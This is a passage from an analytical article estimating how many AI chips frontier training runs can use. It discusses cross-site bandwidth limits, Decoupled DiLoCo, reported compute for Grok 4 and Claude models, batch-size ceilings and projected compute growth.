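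With 60 million tokens per batch on the same 2.4 million H100s, each step takes about 1.9 seconds. The gradient is still 25 terabytes, but a link of about 110 terabits per second is fast enough, and a round trip of 0.1 seconds adds only 5 percent to the step. These gains disappear if the developer uses the larger batch to add chips. At the ceiling of 36 million H100s, the step again takes 0.13 seconds, and each of two sites would need a link of about 1,600 terabits per second.

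Spreading the whole stock of 20 million H100s across continents would be difficult even in the high case. A three-month run would train a model of about 36 trillion parameters. Each step would take about 0.6 seconds with a batch of 60 million tokens, or about 0.05 seconds with 4 million. With the smaller batch, a step would end before a signal could cross an ocean and return. The larger batch would make the delay tolerable, but each of two sites would need 880 terabits per second of bandwidth.

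Two neighboring sites are much easier to combine. Microsoft's Fairwater data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which serve both OpenAI and Microsoft, had about 370,000 and 450,000 H100-equivalents in spring 2026, according to Epoch AI's data. Together they held more than the largest single site at the time. They are about 1,000 kilometers apart, so a signal's round trip takes at least 0.01 seconds. A synchronous run over both would need about 130 terabits per second between them with a batch of 17 million tokens. With a batch of 60 million, it would need about 36 terabits per second, which one or two fiber pairs could carry.

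### Multi-site training so far

Published results on multi-site training cover much smaller runs than these. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on more than one cluster, and Google trained the first Gemini on several pods, but neither company has published enough to calculate the traffic between sites. Meta's 2026 test across four buildings used about a quarter of a percent of that year's chip stock, and its 20-second steps left far more time to exchange gradients than the steps in the examples above.

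Google's Decoupled DiLoCo removes most of the traffic because its groups of chips merge their results only occasionally. If they merged once every 100 steps, traffic for the run on 2.4 million H100s would fall from 1,500 terabits per second to 15, which a single fiber pair could carry. The groups also don't wait for one another, so round-trip delay and differences in chip speed would matter little.

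This is the most plausible way to use tens of millions of chips on one model, although the ceiling would then apply to each group. If each group could use 230,000 H100s, as in the three-month case with whole sequences and 17 million tokens, it would take about 170 groups to use 40 million H100-equivalents. Merging the work of so many groups resembles training on a larger batch, so adding groups should also bring diminishing returns at some point, but the published experiments don't show where.

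### Recent frontier runs

Actual runs use a tiny part of the stock. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is SpaceXAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, close to the 41 percent Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, a run that size would need about 160,000 H100s for three months. That is 0.4 percent of the stock in late 2026.

Other developers appear to train with less. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

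In *backslashN's Shortform* on the discussion site LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that in many cases the models used considerably less, and notes that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replies that the statement covers only most models, so Anthropic's largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s for three months at 40 percent utilization. That is 0.08 percent of the world's stock in late 2026, and 2.7 percent of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic used in December 2025. Anthropic could have trained more than 30 such models at once if it had used its chips for nothing else. Neither the world's supply nor Anthropic's own seems to have limited the size of these runs.

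These runs are closer to the ceilings on useful chips than to the world's chip stock. A dense model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter has about 0.9 trillion parameters. With 100 layers and whole sequences of 8,192 tokens, it would need a batch of about 10 million tokens to use 32,000 H100s. The same calculation for Grok 4 gives about 2 trillion parameters and a batch of about 22 million tokens, which is between the middle and high cases. Neither company has published its model's design or batch size. Many frontier models probably use mixture-of-experts designs, which change the calculation, and newer chips allow smaller batches. Still, batch size could already limit how quickly a developer finishes runs of this size, even though they occupy less than half a percent of the world's chips.

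Ritchie (2026) warns in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30. Researchers can't make any estimate for about half of the models in the data she discusses, and most of those are frontier models. Larger runs than Grok 4's may therefore exist, but even a run 30 times as large would use only about 4.8 million H100s for three months, or 12 percent of the stock.

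The Anthropic statement also raises doubts about how fast the largest runs are growing. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and lead author on the 2018 gradient noise scale paper, said that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though the company can't see their data.

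If the largest run's compute grows fivefold per year and the world's chip stock keeps growing 2.6-fold, the run would take a little over eight years to match what the stock could perform in three months. At 40 percent utilization, the stock of 40 million H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in that time, 250 times as much as Grok 4 used. The largest run would match the capacity of a single site much sooner. At the same utilization, Colossus 2, with its planned 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, about seven times as much as Grok 4 used.
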